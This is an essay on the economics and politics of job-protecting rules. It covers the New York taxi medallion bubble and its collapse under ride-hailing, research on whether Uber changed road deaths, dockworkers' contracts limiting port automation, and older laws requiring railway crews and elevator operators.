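In New York, the price of a medallion rose from $200,000 in 2002 to more than $1 million in 2014, while drivers' incomes hardly changed, according to city records. The table includes later prices from Brooklyn Eagle (2025) and from the city's Taxi Medallion Task Force (2020), a panel that studied the debt crisis after the market collapsed.

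| Date | Price of a medallion | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1937 | $10 | Rosenthal |
| 1985 | $100,000 | Rosenthal |
| 1997 | $200,000 | Rosenthal |
| 2002 | $200,000 | Rosenthal |
| 2006 | nearly $500,000 | Rosenthal |
| 2010 | nearly $700,000 | Rosenthal |
| 2014 | more than $1 million | Rosenthal |
| 2016 | about $600,000 | Brooklyn Eagle |
| November 2019 | $164,518 | Taxi Medallion Task Force |

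Several groups helped push up the price of medallions. Lenders had once asked for large down payments and repayment within five to ten years, but by 2013 many buyers put down nothing, and some loans ran for 50 years or required only interest. One fleet owner, Evgeny Freidman, said openly that he overpaid at city auctions to make the medallions he already owned look more valuable. The city held 16 auctions between 2004 and 2014, and under two mayors it made more than $855 million from sales and from taxes on private transfers. A 2014 city pamphlet advertised medallions with a price graph headed "It's Better than the Stock Market", according to iNFOnews' *Panel says ‘mission-driven’ investors should help cabbies*.

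### Who held the medallions

The cap protected a trade whose members had different interests. The city had reserved roughly half of the medallions for people who drove their own cabs. A few families obtained most of the rest and built fleets. According to city studies, drivers who worked for the fleets typically worked 60 hours a week for less than the minimum wage, without benefits. The cap gave these drivers no asset and, if anything, made them worse off, because they could not run their own cab without paying hundreds of thousands of dollars for a medallion.

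About 4,000 drivers bought medallions between 2002 and 2014, as prices rose towards their peak. One was Mohammed Hoque, an immigrant from Bangladesh who paid $1 million in 2014. His loan payments were $5,000 a month, out of the $6,400 he could expect to earn, and would have totalled $1.7 million. At the market's height, the typical buyer earned about $5,000 a month and paid lenders about $4,500, so many could keep up with their payments only by borrowing more as medallion prices rose.

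By 2019 more than 950 medallion owners had filed for bankruptcy. Some early owners had sold at a profit, and some lenders had sold off their loans before the crash. Medallion Financial, a large lender, cut its medallion loans for years while its president, Andrew Murstein, praised them on television. Many of the people left to defend the cap in 2014 had gained least from it and could be ruined by its collapse.

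### Entry around the rule

Uber arrived in New York in 2011, and Lyft followed. Neither company needed to break the cap on medallions, because a medallion was required only to pick up people who hailed a cab in the street. The city licensed cars that passengers booked in advance under separate rules, with no limit on their number. When booking meant a phone call and a wait, these cars hardly competed with yellow cabs. The apps let passengers on the kerb book a car in seconds, and these rides still legally counted as bookings.

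The owners had most of what Olson thought a group needs to get its way. The fleets were few and well connected. The Taxi and Limousine Commission's first chairman was convicted over a bribery scheme involving an industry lobbyist, and four later heads had worked in the industry. The owners' influence preserved the cap on yellow cabs, but the cap covered only street hails, so they needed a new rule to limit booked rides. In 2015 Mayor Bill de Blasio proposed limiting the growth of ride-hailing fleets, then dropped the plan after Uber campaigned against it. Like Waymo in Illinois, Uber had a large stake in the outcome, and it could also reach its passengers through its app.

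In 2016 a federal appeals court ruled against taxi owners in Chicago, holding that a medallion entitled its owner to run a taxi but not to keep out competing services. New York imposed a temporary cap on ride-hailing cars in 2018, after eight drivers had taken their own lives, three of them medallion owners with overwhelming loans. By January 2019 yellow cabs were providing 6.7 million rides a month, about half the 13 million of January 2013.

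Accounts differ on how much of the crash Uber caused. Matthew Daus, who chaired the commission from 2001 and defended its advertising of medallions, mainly blamed Uber's "exponential growth" (Windels Marx, *NYC Council Medallion Task Force Releases Report!*, 2020). Almost all of the industry veterans Rosenthal interviewed, including many lenders, thought the risky loans would have brought the market down even without ride-hailing. Rosenthal also reports that revenue per cab fell only about 10% after Uber arrived, while medallions lost 90% of their value. The task force found that daily fares per taxi fell much more, by 52% between September 2013 and September 2019. The two figures are hard to reconcile unless Rosenthal's excludes the many idle cabs.

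Even a 10% fall in revenue can sharply lower the price of a permit. Suppose the hypothetical cab takes in $120,000 a year, and the car, fuel and an ordinary driver's wage cost $80,000. A 10% fall in revenue cuts the owner's extra income by 30%, from $40,000 to $28,000. If buyers had expected that income to grow 4% a year and now expect it to shrink 6% a year, the permit's price falls from $1 million to $200,000.

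Some of the loss must have come from the bubble, but probably not all of it. In 2002, before the worst of the lending, a medallion cost $200,000, or about $285,000 in 2019 money, but by November 2019 the average price was $164,518. If the bubble had been the only problem, the price should have fallen back to about its old level. Forced sales may explain part of the gap, but the most likely reason is that a right to run one of about 13,600 taxis is worth less when anyone can drive for an app. Prices in other cities cannot settle the question. The New York Times reported that Philadelphia's taxi authority could not sell medallions at $475,000 and planned to try again at $350,000, but New York's lenders had spread their methods to other cities.

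De Blasio at first refused to fund a bail-out, but the city later backed a debt-relief programme. The owners had lost an asset even though the rule that created it remained in force. Any group that relies on a narrowly worded licence runs the same risk. Ride-hailing still needed drivers, so those who had leased yellow cabs could switch to Uber, perhaps for worse pay, but driverless taxis would not give them that option.

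### Did ride-hailing make the roads safer?

Yellow cabs and Uber cars had much the same kind of drivers, so ride-hailing could change road deaths mainly in two ways. It could get drunk drivers off the road. Legally drunk drivers are about 13 times as likely as sober ones to cause a fatal crash, according to research cited in Marginal Revolution's *Uber and Traffic Fatalities* (2023). It could also put more cars on the road, because drivers cruise between fares and some passengers would otherwise have taken a train, walked or stayed at home.

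Early evidence favoured the first effect. Researchers at Temple University compared drink-driving deaths in 540 Californian townships before and after Uber arrived, using data from 2009 to 2014. Streetsblog USA (2015) reported that deaths fell by an average of 3.6% after the arrival of UberX, the cheap service, and that the fall took about nine months to appear. Uber Black, the luxury service, made no difference, which makes sense if drinkers leave the car at home only when a ride is cheap.

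Noli Brazil and David Kirk then studied the 100 largest US metropolitan areas and found no association between Uber and drink-driving deaths. Kirk told New Hampshire Public Radio (2016) that, besides covering more than one state, their study controlled for more of the things that affect drink-driving, such as alcohol taxes. Their follow-up, *Ridehailing and alcohol-involved traffic fatalities in the United States* (Brazil and Kirk, 2020), used data for 2009 to 2017. It compared monthly alcohol-related traffic deaths in the main county of each area with and without Uber, allowing for the amount of driving, unemployment, population and each county's existing trend. The death rate with Uber was 1.00 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.95 to 1.06).

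That interval is wide enough to include the Californian result. For all road deaths the ratio was 1.01, with an interval from 0.97 to 1.06, which is consistent with a rise or fall of 3%. "No association" means that Brazil and Kirk could not detect an effect of the size other researchers report. They did find an association in densely populated counties, where alcohol-related deaths were 9% higher with Uber and all road deaths were 6% higher.

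Barrios, Hochberg and Yi (2020), in *The Cost of Convenience*, concluded that ride-hailing kills more people than it saves. They compared the change in road deaths after Uber or Lyft first launched in each American city with the change in cities where neither had yet launched. This difference-in-differences design removes the effect of anything that influenced all cities alike. Deaths rose by about 3% after the launch, among pedestrians as well as people in cars, and the increase was still there three years later. Driving, traffic delays and new car registrations also rose, and drink-driving deaths did not fall. Barrios and colleagues also cite a survey in which only 39% of respondents said they would otherwise have driven, shared a car or taken a taxi. They valued the lives lost at between $5.33 billion and $13.24 billion a year.

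City Observatory's *Unsafe Uber?* makes several objections to this result. One is that petrol became much cheaper in late 2014, just as ride-hailing spread, and people drove more. This objection is weak, because Barrios and colleagues say their estimates hold when they control for petrol prices. Another is that death rates per mile rose faster between 2014 and 2016 in rural areas, where there was hardly any ride-hailing, than in cities (7.7% against 3.9%). This shows that something else was making roads more dangerous, but ride-hailing could still have added to the deaths. The strongest objection is that the estimated rise in deaths was about the same all week, even though people use ride-hailing most on Friday and Saturday nights.

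Anderson and Davis (2021), in *Uber and Alcohol-Related Traffic Fatalities*, thought that launch dates were the real problem. Uber might launch in a city and carry very few people for a year, and a suburb might see almost none of its cars. They persuaded Uber to give them monthly trip counts for each census tract, an area of about 4,000 people. Whether Uber had launched explained less than 3% of the variation in how much people used it. They then estimated

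y_it = β₀ + β₁·Rideshare_it + δ_t + γ_i + ε_it

where

- y_it records whether tract i had a fatal crash involving alcohol in month t;
- Rideshare_it is the amount of Uber activity in and around the tract, scaled so that 1 is the average level in 2019;
- δ_t absorbs anything that changed everywhere in a given month;
- γ_i absorbs anything permanent about the tract, such as a dangerous junction;
- ε_it is whatever remains unexplained.

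Rising Uber activity was associated with a fall of 0.043 percentage points in the monthly chance of a fatal crash, or 6.1% of the average chance of 0.705%. Over 36,780 tracts and 12 months, with an average of 1.13 deaths per fatal crash, that makes 214 lives saved in 2019. For all road deaths, the estimate was 494 lives saved, a reduction of 4.0%. The published version of the paper raised the overall reduction to 5.4%, according to Marginal Revolution. These percentages apply to the places in the sample. The 494 lives are about 1.5% of the roughly 34,000 people who died on American roads in an average year.

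Several checks support the result. Uber activity had no measurable effect on deaths in the daytime, when few people drive home drunk. Later Uber activity also did not predict changes in drink-driving deaths in the years before Uber existed, which suggests that Uber had not simply grown in places that were already becoming safer. When Anderson and Davis used launch dates instead of trip counts, as most earlier researchers had, they got eight estimates, some positive and some negative, none statistically significant. But the trip data end in January 2017, so the figures for 2019 assume that the relationship held as Uber grew. Uber's staff also had the final say on which data to release, although neither economist took money from the company. Uber prefers to cite a Houston study in which crash injuries fell by 23.8% on Friday and Saturday nights, far more than any national estimate.

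Poor measurement explains the null results better than it explains the rise in deaths. If launch dates are a noisy stand-in for actual use, the noise should usually pull an estimate towards zero rather than produce a steady 3% rise. Barrios and colleagues also used Google search volume for Uber and Lyft as a measure of use, and still found more deaths. Geography probably explains some of the disagreement. Barrios and colleagues found the rise mainly in large cities and in cities where many people had used public transport, much as Brazil and Kirk found it in dense counties. Uber trips may replace train journeys in the middle of a big city, whereas in a spread-out suburb they may well replace drunk driving.

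Morrison, Kirk and colleagues (2022) reached a similar view in their research review, *Ride-Hailing and Road Traffic Crashes*. They judged the evidence for fewer alcohol-related crashes moderately strong, but thought that increases in other crashes could cancel out the gain entirely. The reviewers included Kirk and Brazil, who had found no effect. Results from abroad are also mixed. A Madrid study, summarised in the editorial *Human factors in transport and road safety*, found fewer deaths and serious injuries after Uber and its rival Cabify arrived, but more minor injuries in the central districts. More low-speed traffic would produce that pattern.

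So ride-hailing probably reduces drink-driving deaths, but its effect on all deaths is small and could go either way in a given city. This gives the taxi trade's case some support, though not on the usual ground for licensing, which is driver competence. If extra cars on crowded streets cause deaths, limiting their number may save lives however well the drivers drive. Crowded streets were also a concern of the lawmakers of 1937. But this argument would not justify limiting yellow cabs alone.

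The evidence for New York itself is especially poor. Anderson and Davis had to leave the city out because it publishes its own trip counts, which anyone could have used to work out Uber's confidential figures for everywhere else. One researcher who did study New York found fewer deaths after Uber arrived. But Morrison and others, using the city's trip records, found more crashes where there were more rides, particularly crashes that injured pedestrians.

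## Union contracts and strikes: automation at ports

Dockworkers rely on union contracts, and on the threat to strike when one expires, because they have no permit like the taxi medallion. On the American East and Gulf coasts, they have used that threat to keep fully automated equipment out of container terminals. West Coast dockworkers, who belong to a different union, agreed to allow it.

### Power at a bottleneck

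In autumn 2026 about 250 security guards threatened to close much of the country's largest port complex. The guards check identification at the gates of six container terminals in Los Angeles and Long Beach, and belong to the International Longshore and Warehouse Union (ILWU), which represents West Coast dockworkers. They are about 2% of the union's workforce there, but their terminals handle 85% of the cargo at Long Beach, and thousands of other dockworkers might have refused to cross their picket lines (Donegan 2026, *Strike vote by security workers threatens to halt most cargo*). More than 110 trade associations pressed for a settlement (Schuler 2026, *More Than 110 Trade Groups Urge Deal*). The two sides reached a tentative agreement on 21 November, the day the guards' contract expired. The employers' last reported offer would have raised a full-time guard's average earnings from more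 than $170,000 a year to $198,000 (MyNewsLA 2026, *Security Workers Reach Deal, Averting Strike at LA, Long Beach Ports*).

Automation does not seem to have been at issue, but the sums involved explain how so few people could bargain so well. A raise of $28,000 for each of 250 guards costs $7 million a year. American coastal ports handled about $1.5 trillion of container trade in 2020, according to *Port Infrastructure* (2024), by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. Los Angeles and Long Beach handle more than 31% of the country's container cargo. On those rough figures, more than $600 million of goods passes through the guards' terminals on an average day, so the whole annual raise equals about 1% of the value of one day's cargo. A strike usually delays goods rather than destroying them, but a few days of idle ships and empty shelves could easily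 cost more than the raise. Much of that loss falls on importers, who take no part in the negotiations, which is why their trade associations want a deal at almost any price.

Shippers have few ways to avoid the dockworkers' union. One labour agreement covers all 29 ports on the West Coast, so a ship that diverts from Los Angeles to Oakland still depends on the same union. Replacing the workers is also hard, because qualifying for the most skilled jobs, such as operating a crane, can take more than a decade, according to the UCLA Labor Center's *Automation and the Future of Dockwork* (2024).

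Dockworkers in Los Angeles and Long Beach earn 83% more on average than nearby residents who work elsewhere. The UCLA Labor Center finds that a premium remains after adjusting for age, sex, ethnicity and education, and much of it is probably economic rent. Dock jobs are not sold as taxi medallions are, so newcomers have to wait for one rather than borrow heavily to buy it. More than 10,000 "casual" workers at the two ports take leftover shifts, without medical benefits or a vote in the union, and may wait several years to register as regular dockworkers. Those who register earn the premium, so each generation of members has it to lose.

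### The strike of 2024

Dockworkers from Maine to Texas belong to the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), which bargains with the United States Maritime Alliance (USMX), a group representing shipping lines, terminal operators and port associations. The contract in place before their 2024 dispute already prohibited fully automated terminals and equipment, and allowed partial automation only with protections such as retraining, according to S&P Global (2023). At a union meeting in Florida in July 2023, the ILA's president, Harold Daggett, showed delegates a video of automated vehicles carrying containers around Pier 400 in Los Angeles. He wanted no such terminal on the East Coast.

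The contract expired on 30 September 2024, five weeks before a presidential election, and about 45,000 dockworkers went on strike for three days. (FreightWaves' *ILA, port employers sign historic 6-year contract* gives the number of container workers under the contract as 24,000, so the larger figure may include other members.) They returned to work after the employers agreed to raise top hourly pay by 62% over six years, from $39 to $63. The deal depended on the two sides reaching an agreement on automation by 15 January 2025, Fortune (2025) reported.

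Talks broke down in November over semi-automation. The ILA told its members that it welcomed technology "only when a human being remains at the helm", and that both full and semi-automation replace jobs. The dispute centred on rail-mounted gantry cranes, which straddle rows of containers in a terminal's yard and stack them. Angell (2024) reports in *ILA targets rail-mounted gantry cranes amid impasse in port labor talks* that Virginia had used such cranes since 2007 and New York and New Jersey since 2014.

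The employers said they only wanted to use equipment that the old contract allowed. In a statement carried by India Seatrade News, they claimed that one terminal with room for 775,000 containers had nearly doubled its volume after installing the cranes, and that hours worked had risen just as much. Even if accurate, this describes a single terminal, and some of the extra cargo may have come from other ports, where dockworkers would have lost hours.

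The two sides settled in January 2025, after Donald Trump, then president-elect, publicly backed the union. The employers gave up their automation demands in return for new contract language on technology, according to Lloyd's List (2025). Nearly 99% of voting members approved the deal, Fortune (2025) reported.

Union members had secured a 62% raise by October, but the union was still prepared to strike again over cranes. Acemoglu and Robinson's argument implies that a union that fears for its own survival would do this, while Olson's implies that enough money would end the fight. The evidence only weakly favours Acemoglu and Robinson, because the raise did not compensate members for lost jobs. A dockworker displaced by a crane gets nothing from a $63 hourly wage, so members who cared only about personal income would also have wanted limits on cranes. Nothing in the vote suggests that members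 would have taken the money while their leaders held out.

### What the 2025 contract allows

USMX's *Master Contract*, which runs until 30 September 2030, bans fully automated terminals and fully automated container-handling equipment, and defines "fully-automated" as "devoid of human interaction". It also bans remote operation of ship-to-shore cranes, which lift containers between a ship and the quay.

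Read literally, the contract's definition of full automation covers only machines that are devoid of human interaction. The GAO reports that a semi-automated machine may need a person only to guide the container through the last few inches. Such a machine would fall outside the definition, so the contract restrains employers mostly through its approval procedure and staffing rules.

An employer must complete the procedure before buying new equipment or software.

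| Stage | Time limit |
|---|---|
| The employer sends the union a letter describing the technology, its effects on safety and productivity, and the proposed staffing, and then negotiates with the local branches | 120 days |
| If they agree, the two chairs of a joint committee, one from each side, review the agreement | 30 days |
| If they do not agree, the committee, with three members from each side, tries to settle the matter | 30 days |
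| If the committee fails, the dispute goes to an arbitrator | within 30 days |
| The arbitrator issues a binding award | 30 days after the arbitration ends |

A dispute can therefore take about six months to reach an arbitrator, plus the time for hearings and another month for the award. Each decision covers one port or terminal, so an employer with five terminals may have to go through the process five times. Small changes that affect no jobs or hours can skip the process if both chairs agree.

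The union cannot delay a semi-automated machine indefinitely, because the arbitrator makes the final decision. The employer must describe the machine's effects on safety, but the contract sets no safety standard that would entitle a machine to approval. The contract would ban a crane without an operator even if the crane had run for ten years without injuring anyone.

An operator that installs technology in breach of these rules owes $10,000 a day to the local container royalty fund, which supplements dockworkers' pay. At the current top rate of $54 an hour, that would pay for about 23 eight-hour shifts before benefits. A large terminal might save more than that on labour and decide to pay. The union may also withhold labour, a stronger sanction, if the operator is found in breach and refuses to acknowledge it.

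The staffing rules apply to yard cranes installed after the contract was signed, while older rail-mounted cranes keep the staffing they had. An ILA member must control the container's movement when a new crane serves a ship or a truck, but can do so remotely. A terminal serving ships and trucks at the same time needs at least one operator per crane. If it is serving only ships, local negotiators set the number. This minimum creates jobs only when a terminal adds cranes, and the signed contract has it in place of the requirement Fortune reported in January, under which ports would have to hire new workers when they modernised.

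Suppose a hypothetical yard has 36 cranes and one person in a control room could look after four of them. The terminal would need 9 operators per shift without the minimum of one operator per crane, and 36 with it. At $432 per operator for an eight-hour shift, the extra 27 would cost about $11,700 per shift, or $7 million over 600 shifts a year. The employer could still stack containers closer together, but would lose most of the saving on operators.

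The staffing minimum is a human-presence rule, and the ILA openly defended its position as a way to keep jobs. The union did not need the moral ally that Yandle's theory predicts, because it could close a coast's ports by striking and did not have to convince a legislature that the machines were dangerous.

### The Norfolk cranes

A contract binds only those who sign it, and this has led to a dispute in Virginia. State law there prohibits state agencies from bargaining with unions, so the Virginia Port Authority set up an operating company, Virginia International Terminals, to bargain with them. The company is a member of the employers' alliance. In August 2025 the ILA sued the port authority, saying it had interfered with the new contract because automated rail-mounted cranes were installed at Norfolk International Terminals without consultation. The authority replied, among other things,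 that it was not the employer and had no obligation to recognise the contract.

Judge Jamar K. Walker dismissed the suit on 26 February 2026. Chirls explains in *Court dismisses longshore union lawsuit against Virginia ports over automation* that the dismissal was without prejudice, meaning it rested mainly on technical aspects of the filing and the union may sue again. Walker repeated the union's account of the installation in his decision, but judges normally assume a plaintiff's allegations are true at this stage, so this is not a finding that anyone broke the contract.

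Six more of the cranes arrived on 9 November 2026, according to a port authority statement in The Maritime Executive's *Port of Virginia North Berth Progresses with Arrival of New RTGs* (2026). The authority bought them in 2023, before the present contract existed, and expects to have 36 in place when it finishes the nearly $150 million project in spring 2027. The authority may have found a gap in the rule, as Uber did with the medallion, but a narrower one, because its operating company is still a party to the contract and union members still work on the dock.

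### The West Coast lets the machines in

The ILWU had accepted mechanical cargo handling in 1960, and it made two further bargains over technology in the 2000s. In 2002 the employers wanted scanners and software to record containers, a job that marine clerks did largely by hand. In the dispute that followed, the employers locked the dockworkers out for ten days, until President George W. Bush obtained a court order under the Taft-Hartley Act to reopen the ports. The resulting contract allowed the new systems and guaranteed work for the clerks already on the register. The 2008 contract gave employers the right to build fully mechanised and robotic terminals, and in return the union got the work of maintaining and repairing the new equipment.

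The first automated cargo-handling equipment reached the Port of Los Angeles in 2014. By January 2024, three of the 12 terminals at Los Angeles and Long Beach had some degree of automation, and a fourth was reportedly planning it, according to the UCLA Labor Center. Between 2015 and 2021, the union's workforce at the two ports grew by 11.2%, compared with 8.4% at other West Coast ports. Container volume at the two ports grew by more than 30%, so each worker handled roughly 17% more containers. Automation can explain only part of that increase, because most terminals were still conventional.

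Permission to automate did not end disputes over who does the remaining work. At Pier 400, the terminal in Daggett's video, clerks and management disagreed over who should apply the software codes that planners use to group containers in the yard. ILWU Local 63's *SCAA-0012-2025* (2025), an arbitration decision issued that November, relied on earlier rulings that the contract's technology provisions, which apply terminal by terminal, cover only disputes involving new technology. The clerks' claim to yard planning is therefore valid along the whole coast. According to ILWU Local 63, the clerks won the work and payment for the shifts they had missed.

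Timing may partly explain the difference between the coasts. West Coast dockworkers agreed to automation in 2008, before the region had any automated terminals. By 2023, the ILA, which represents East and Gulf Coast dockworkers, could show its members a film of one.

### Are automated docks safer?

The safety argument for automating ports is that it moves workers away from 30-tonne containers that could crush them. Most of the people the GAO interviewed thought terminal work could be dangerous because of the heavy equipment and trucks. One operator said its gate clerks, who used to deal face to face with nearly 5,000 trucks a day, now work remotely.

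The evidence that automation reduces injuries is much weaker than this reasoning suggests. The GAO's summary says that stakeholders "agreed" automation can improve safety, but the body of the report attributes the view to "some" of them, which it defines as 12 to 22 of the 34 it interviewed. Twenty-five of the 34 were ports or terminal operators, and only two were unions. The GAO also looked for studies published since 2018 and for data on the effects of automation, but it found too few studies to draw broad conclusions, and no data.

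One unnamed operator told the GAO that its terminal had two or three injuries a month, some of them fatal in the past, and none in the months after it adopted automated gantry cranes. Luck is an unlikely explanation, since at a steady two injuries a month, the chance of three months without one is about 1 in 400. But the GAO gives neither the number of months nor the hours worked, and a terminal that has just changed its layout may have changed much else. Operators with worse experiences also had less reason to volunteer them.

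The usual precedent is the shipping container. Gangs once moved sacks and crates by hand or in slings inside ships' holds, and dock injuries fell after containers took most of these workers out of the holds. Injuries fell partly because there were fewer dockworkers to injure. American safety statistics adjust for workforce size by counting injuries per 200,000 hours, a year's work for 100 full-time employees. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 dockworkers suffer 100 injuries a year, and that containers allow 300 workers to move the same cargo with 30 injuries. Injuries fall by 70%, both in total and per tonne, which is a real gain. But the rate stays at 10 per 200,000 hours, so the job is just as dangerous for the remaining workers. Claims about the safety of automated terminals should include injuries both per hour worked and per tonne.

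The UCLA Labor Center was more sceptical than the GAO. For a study that the California legislature commissioned in a 2020 law, it worked with a panel of union, employer and port representatives and two legislative appointees. It concluded that neither the panel's experience nor the published research clearly shows automated equipment to be safer, more productive or cheaper than conventional equipment. It also reported broad agreement that automation could pose immediate safety risks to workers.

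The two reports conflict less than they appear to, because the GAO recorded what automation can do and the UCLA Labor Center asked what anyone had demonstrated. Both could also be right. A yard with no people in it is safe while everything works, but some operators told the GAO that automated equipment breaks down more often and cannot cope with unexpected events. People then have to intervene, which brings back some of the danger if they go in among the machines.

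Most of any safety gain from port automation would go to dockworkers, so those who vote to keep a machine out are largely accepting the risk themselves. That makes their choice easier to defend than a taxi drivers' campaign against automated taxis, in which the passengers and pedestrians who might benefit from a safer taxi have no say. However, truck drivers who enter the terminals also bear some of the risk.

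The ILA's contract also allows much of the possible safety gain. The operator of a new yard crane can sit in an office, away from the stacks. If the contract leads to more injuries, the cause is probably its ban on fully automated vehicles, which keeps drivers on the ground among the heavy equipment.

### How much of the delay is the union's doing?

American ports have automated less than large foreign ones. The GAO found automated cargo-handling equipment at four of the ten largest American container ports and at nine of ten selected foreign ports. However, the GAO chose the foreign ports from the world's 21 busiest, and busy ports have the most to gain from automation.

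Operators told the GAO that recovering the cost of automated equipment could take 10 to 20 years or more, by which time the machines would be near the end of their working lives. One person said a worthwhile return requires handling at least the equivalent of 2.5 to 3 million twenty-foot containers a year, which is more than most American ports handle. Foreign hubs such as Singapore also move many containers from one ship to another, which is easier to automate than loading them onto trucks and trains.

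Automated port equipment is not always faster than conventional equipment. Two operators, one American and one foreign, said theirs was still slower after several years. Another tried remote cranes in its yard, found them slower and went back to its earlier equipment. Fog and rain can also block the cameras' view. The best results came from an operator that spent ten years rebuilding its terminals into one automated terminal. It told the GAO that it had doubled its capacity and become the most productive in the country, though its equipment broke down more often and its labour costs rose, partly because it was handling more cargo. Automation seems better at fitting more containers onto scarce land than at moving each one quickly.

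Most of the 18 American port authorities and terminal operators that the GAO asked said that labour was a factor in their decisions about automation. But only three to five said they had not adopted automated equipment because they worried about its effect on their workers or expected the union to resist. Contracts can also discourage automation without forbidding it. Some require a terminal to keep a minimum number of union workers whatever it installs, so the machines save less money and the 10-to-20-year payback period gets longer.

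Comparing the two coasts suggests that the ILA's ban has stopped some terminals from automating fully and made no difference to most. West Coast employers have had the right to build robotic terminals since 2008, and about 15 years later a quarter of the terminals at the country's two busiest ports had some automation. Those ports had unusually strong reasons to automate, including their size and California's emissions targets, which pushed some operators towards electric driverless vehicles. The East Coast would probably have automated a smaller share of its terminals if it had dropped its ban in 2008. The comparison is crude, since the ILWU's staffing rules and the prospect of a dispute may have discouraged West Coast employers too.

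The same seems to be true of a federal rule that protects dock jobs. Since 2019, the rule has barred a port grant programme from funding fully automated cargo equipment that would cause a net loss of good jobs. Officials flagged 11 applications between 2019 and 2022 as possible cases, but found on closer review that none included such equipment.

Cost and speed could become weaker reasons not to automate as equipment gets cheaper and software improves. The ban would then keep out machines that more employers wanted, and employers would have to concede more to remove it. The West Coast dockworkers' main contracts expire in 2028 and the ILA's in 2030, so both unions will have to bargain over automation again within four years.

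## Laws that require a person: elevators, ships and railways

In 1907 Arkansas passed a law requiring long freight trains to carry an engineer, a fireman, a conductor and three brakemen. Firemen fed the fires of steam engines, and brakemen had once climbed along the roofs of moving wagons to turn the brakes by hand. By the 1960s diesel engines had no fire to feed and compressed air worked the brakes, but Arkansas still required the same crew. The railways sued. In 1968 the US Supreme Court upheld the law, because the evidence on safety conflicted and the justices thought a legislature should weigh it.

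A law requiring a person can outlast the hazard behind it. Legislators usually name a worker, such as a fireman, rather than a level of risk, so the rule stays the same when the risk falls. Unlike the dockworkers' contracts, it has no expiry date. It stays in force unless opponents win a repeal, and by the time they try, supporters may have found new reasons for it, which are sometimes good. On a diesel, for example, a fireman can watch the track on the far side of the cab and call for help if the engineer falls ill.

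Elevator operators, seafarers and railway workers have all relied on rules that require a person, with very different results. Opponents of robotaxis seek the same kind of rule when they ask for a driver on board.

### The elevator operator's job

In the early twentieth century, an elevator operator drove the car with a switch, judged by eye when it was level with the floor, and opened and closed the doors. The doorway was especially dangerous. New Hampshire Public Radio recounted that passengers sometimes jumped for a departing car, and if one tripped, the operator might not have time to stop. Many building codes therefore required a competent operator. One local code in New York State required someone at least 18 years old, with experience and "of reliable and industrious habits", but it exempted fully automatic push-button elevators, so an owner could avoid the rule by installing one.

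New York City's code also recognised elevators without operators. *Article 14. Elevators*, which treats installations from 1938 onwards as new, defines a "self-service elevator" as one that passengers operate themselves by pressing buttons. It also defines an interlock, a device that stops the car from leaving a landing until the door there is locked shut. An interlock protects against much of the danger at the doorway whether or not the car has an operator.

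New York's elevator operators do not seem to have won any general law requiring an attendant in push-button elevators. They had a union contract and could strike.

### Did the 1945 strike bring in the automatic elevator?

According to a popular story, the public refused to ride in driverless elevators until a strike changed people's minds. In New Hampshire Public Radio's version, people in 1900 walked into a driverless elevator and straight back out, and a 1945 strike then cost New York $100 million in lost taxes.

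The strike was large. In May 1945 members of a building workers' local, which represented 13,000 operators and maintenance workers in 5,000 Manhattan loft and office buildings, voted 6,780 to 199 to walk out, according to Keller (1945) in *Trade Union Notes*, a column in a Trotskyist newspaper. They struck in late September. *Lift Workers' Strike* (1945), in New Zealand's Timaru Herald, reported that on the fifth day, with thousands of other workers still idle, the War Labor Board persuaded both sides to accept arbitration. Parziale (2021), in a thesis on this strike and a dock strike of the same period, attributes much of their force to workers in other trades who respected the picket lines.

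The technology, however, is much older. *The History of Operatorless Elevators*, Gray's series for the trade magazine Elevator World, reports that a Boston engineer patented a push-button control in 1886 and that some private houses and small apartment buildings had elevators without operators by the early 1900s. These elevators answered one call at a time, and passengers had to open and close the doors. That was tolerable in a house but impractical in an office tower during the morning rush.

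In 1925 engineers at Otis, the largest elevator manufacturer, finished a system called collective control. It stored every call and stopped in floor order for passengers going the same way. Otis calculated that two elevators running all day and night needed four operators, who cost about $4,000 a year. But passengers still had to work the doors by hand. Gray suggests that the powered doors of the time may not have been safe enough without an operator, and owners rarely put this version in busy buildings.

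The last step came around 1950. The first new office building with self-service elevators was the Atlantic Refining Company's in Dallas, followed a few months later by one in New Orleans, according to the Southeastern Architectural Archive (2011). Even then some engineers had doubts. Joshua Shirley, a construction supervisor at Otis, applied for a patent in May 1950 on the grounds that elevators without operators were not practical in busy offices. His alternative was a camera in each car and an operator at a console in the lobby, who would ask passengers for their floor and press the button for them. (Robotaxi companies now use remote staff in a somewhat similar way.)

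The automatic elevator had existed for decades before the strike, so the strike cannot have produced it. Versions that could handle heavy traffic did not appear in a new office building until five years after the strike, and the first buildings to use them were in Dallas and New Orleans, not New York. The strike probably gave New York owners another reason to buy these elevators once they worked well, since an elevator without an operator keeps running during a walk-out. It is hard to tell how much difference that made, because owners also wanted to save wages and were putting up many new buildings after the war.

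### Why the operators lost so quickly

New York had 35,000 elevator operators in 1950 and 10,000 in 1963, a fall of 71%, or about 9% a year, according to figures from the union president Thomas Shortman in *Elevator Man Headed for Extinction* (1963). Few operators expected this. When a Philadelphia newspaper asked some in December 1952, they said that replacing them would take many, many years.

Rising labour costs contributed. The Empire State Building employed 100 operators for its 74 elevators, and in 1963 its managers decided to automate 58 of them for $2 million. They expected to recover the money within five years by dismissing 65 operators. If wages were the only saving, each operator must have cost at least $6,150 a year, about six times the $1,000 that Otis had assumed in 1927, although consumer prices had not even doubled since then. The union had presumably helped to raise pay,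 which made automatic elevators a better investment.

The operators were also much easier to replace than dockworkers. A shipping line that wants to avoid a dockworkers' union has to use ports on another coast, but the owner of an office building could replace its operators without asking any other owner. New buildings could open with automatic elevators, with no operators to dismiss. Strikes also became harder, and Parziale argues that employers responded to the solidarity of 1945 and 1946 by securing the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947, which restricted sympathy strikes.

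The union had less to lose than its operators did, because its members also included maintenance workers, whom automatic elevators did not make redundant. Acemoglu and Robinson's argument implies that a union representing several occupations should fight less hard than one representing a single occupation. Shortman seems to fit this, as he calmly predicted that the elevator man would be "a thing of the past" within a decade.

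Reliable accident comparisons are hard to find for the years when attended and automatic elevators were both common. Most of the surviving evidence comes from people selling machines. In 1926 Otis advertised push-button elevators as "Safer and surer than human hands and heads", though the advertised model still carried an operator to close the doors. Elevator World's *1950s Innovations in Elevator Cab Design* quotes a patent application in which the inventor Charles Lerch called automatic elevators "substantially safer" because the doors and levelling no longer depended on human judgment. His reasoning is plausible, since misjudged levels and doors were well-known dangers, but he offered no accident rates.

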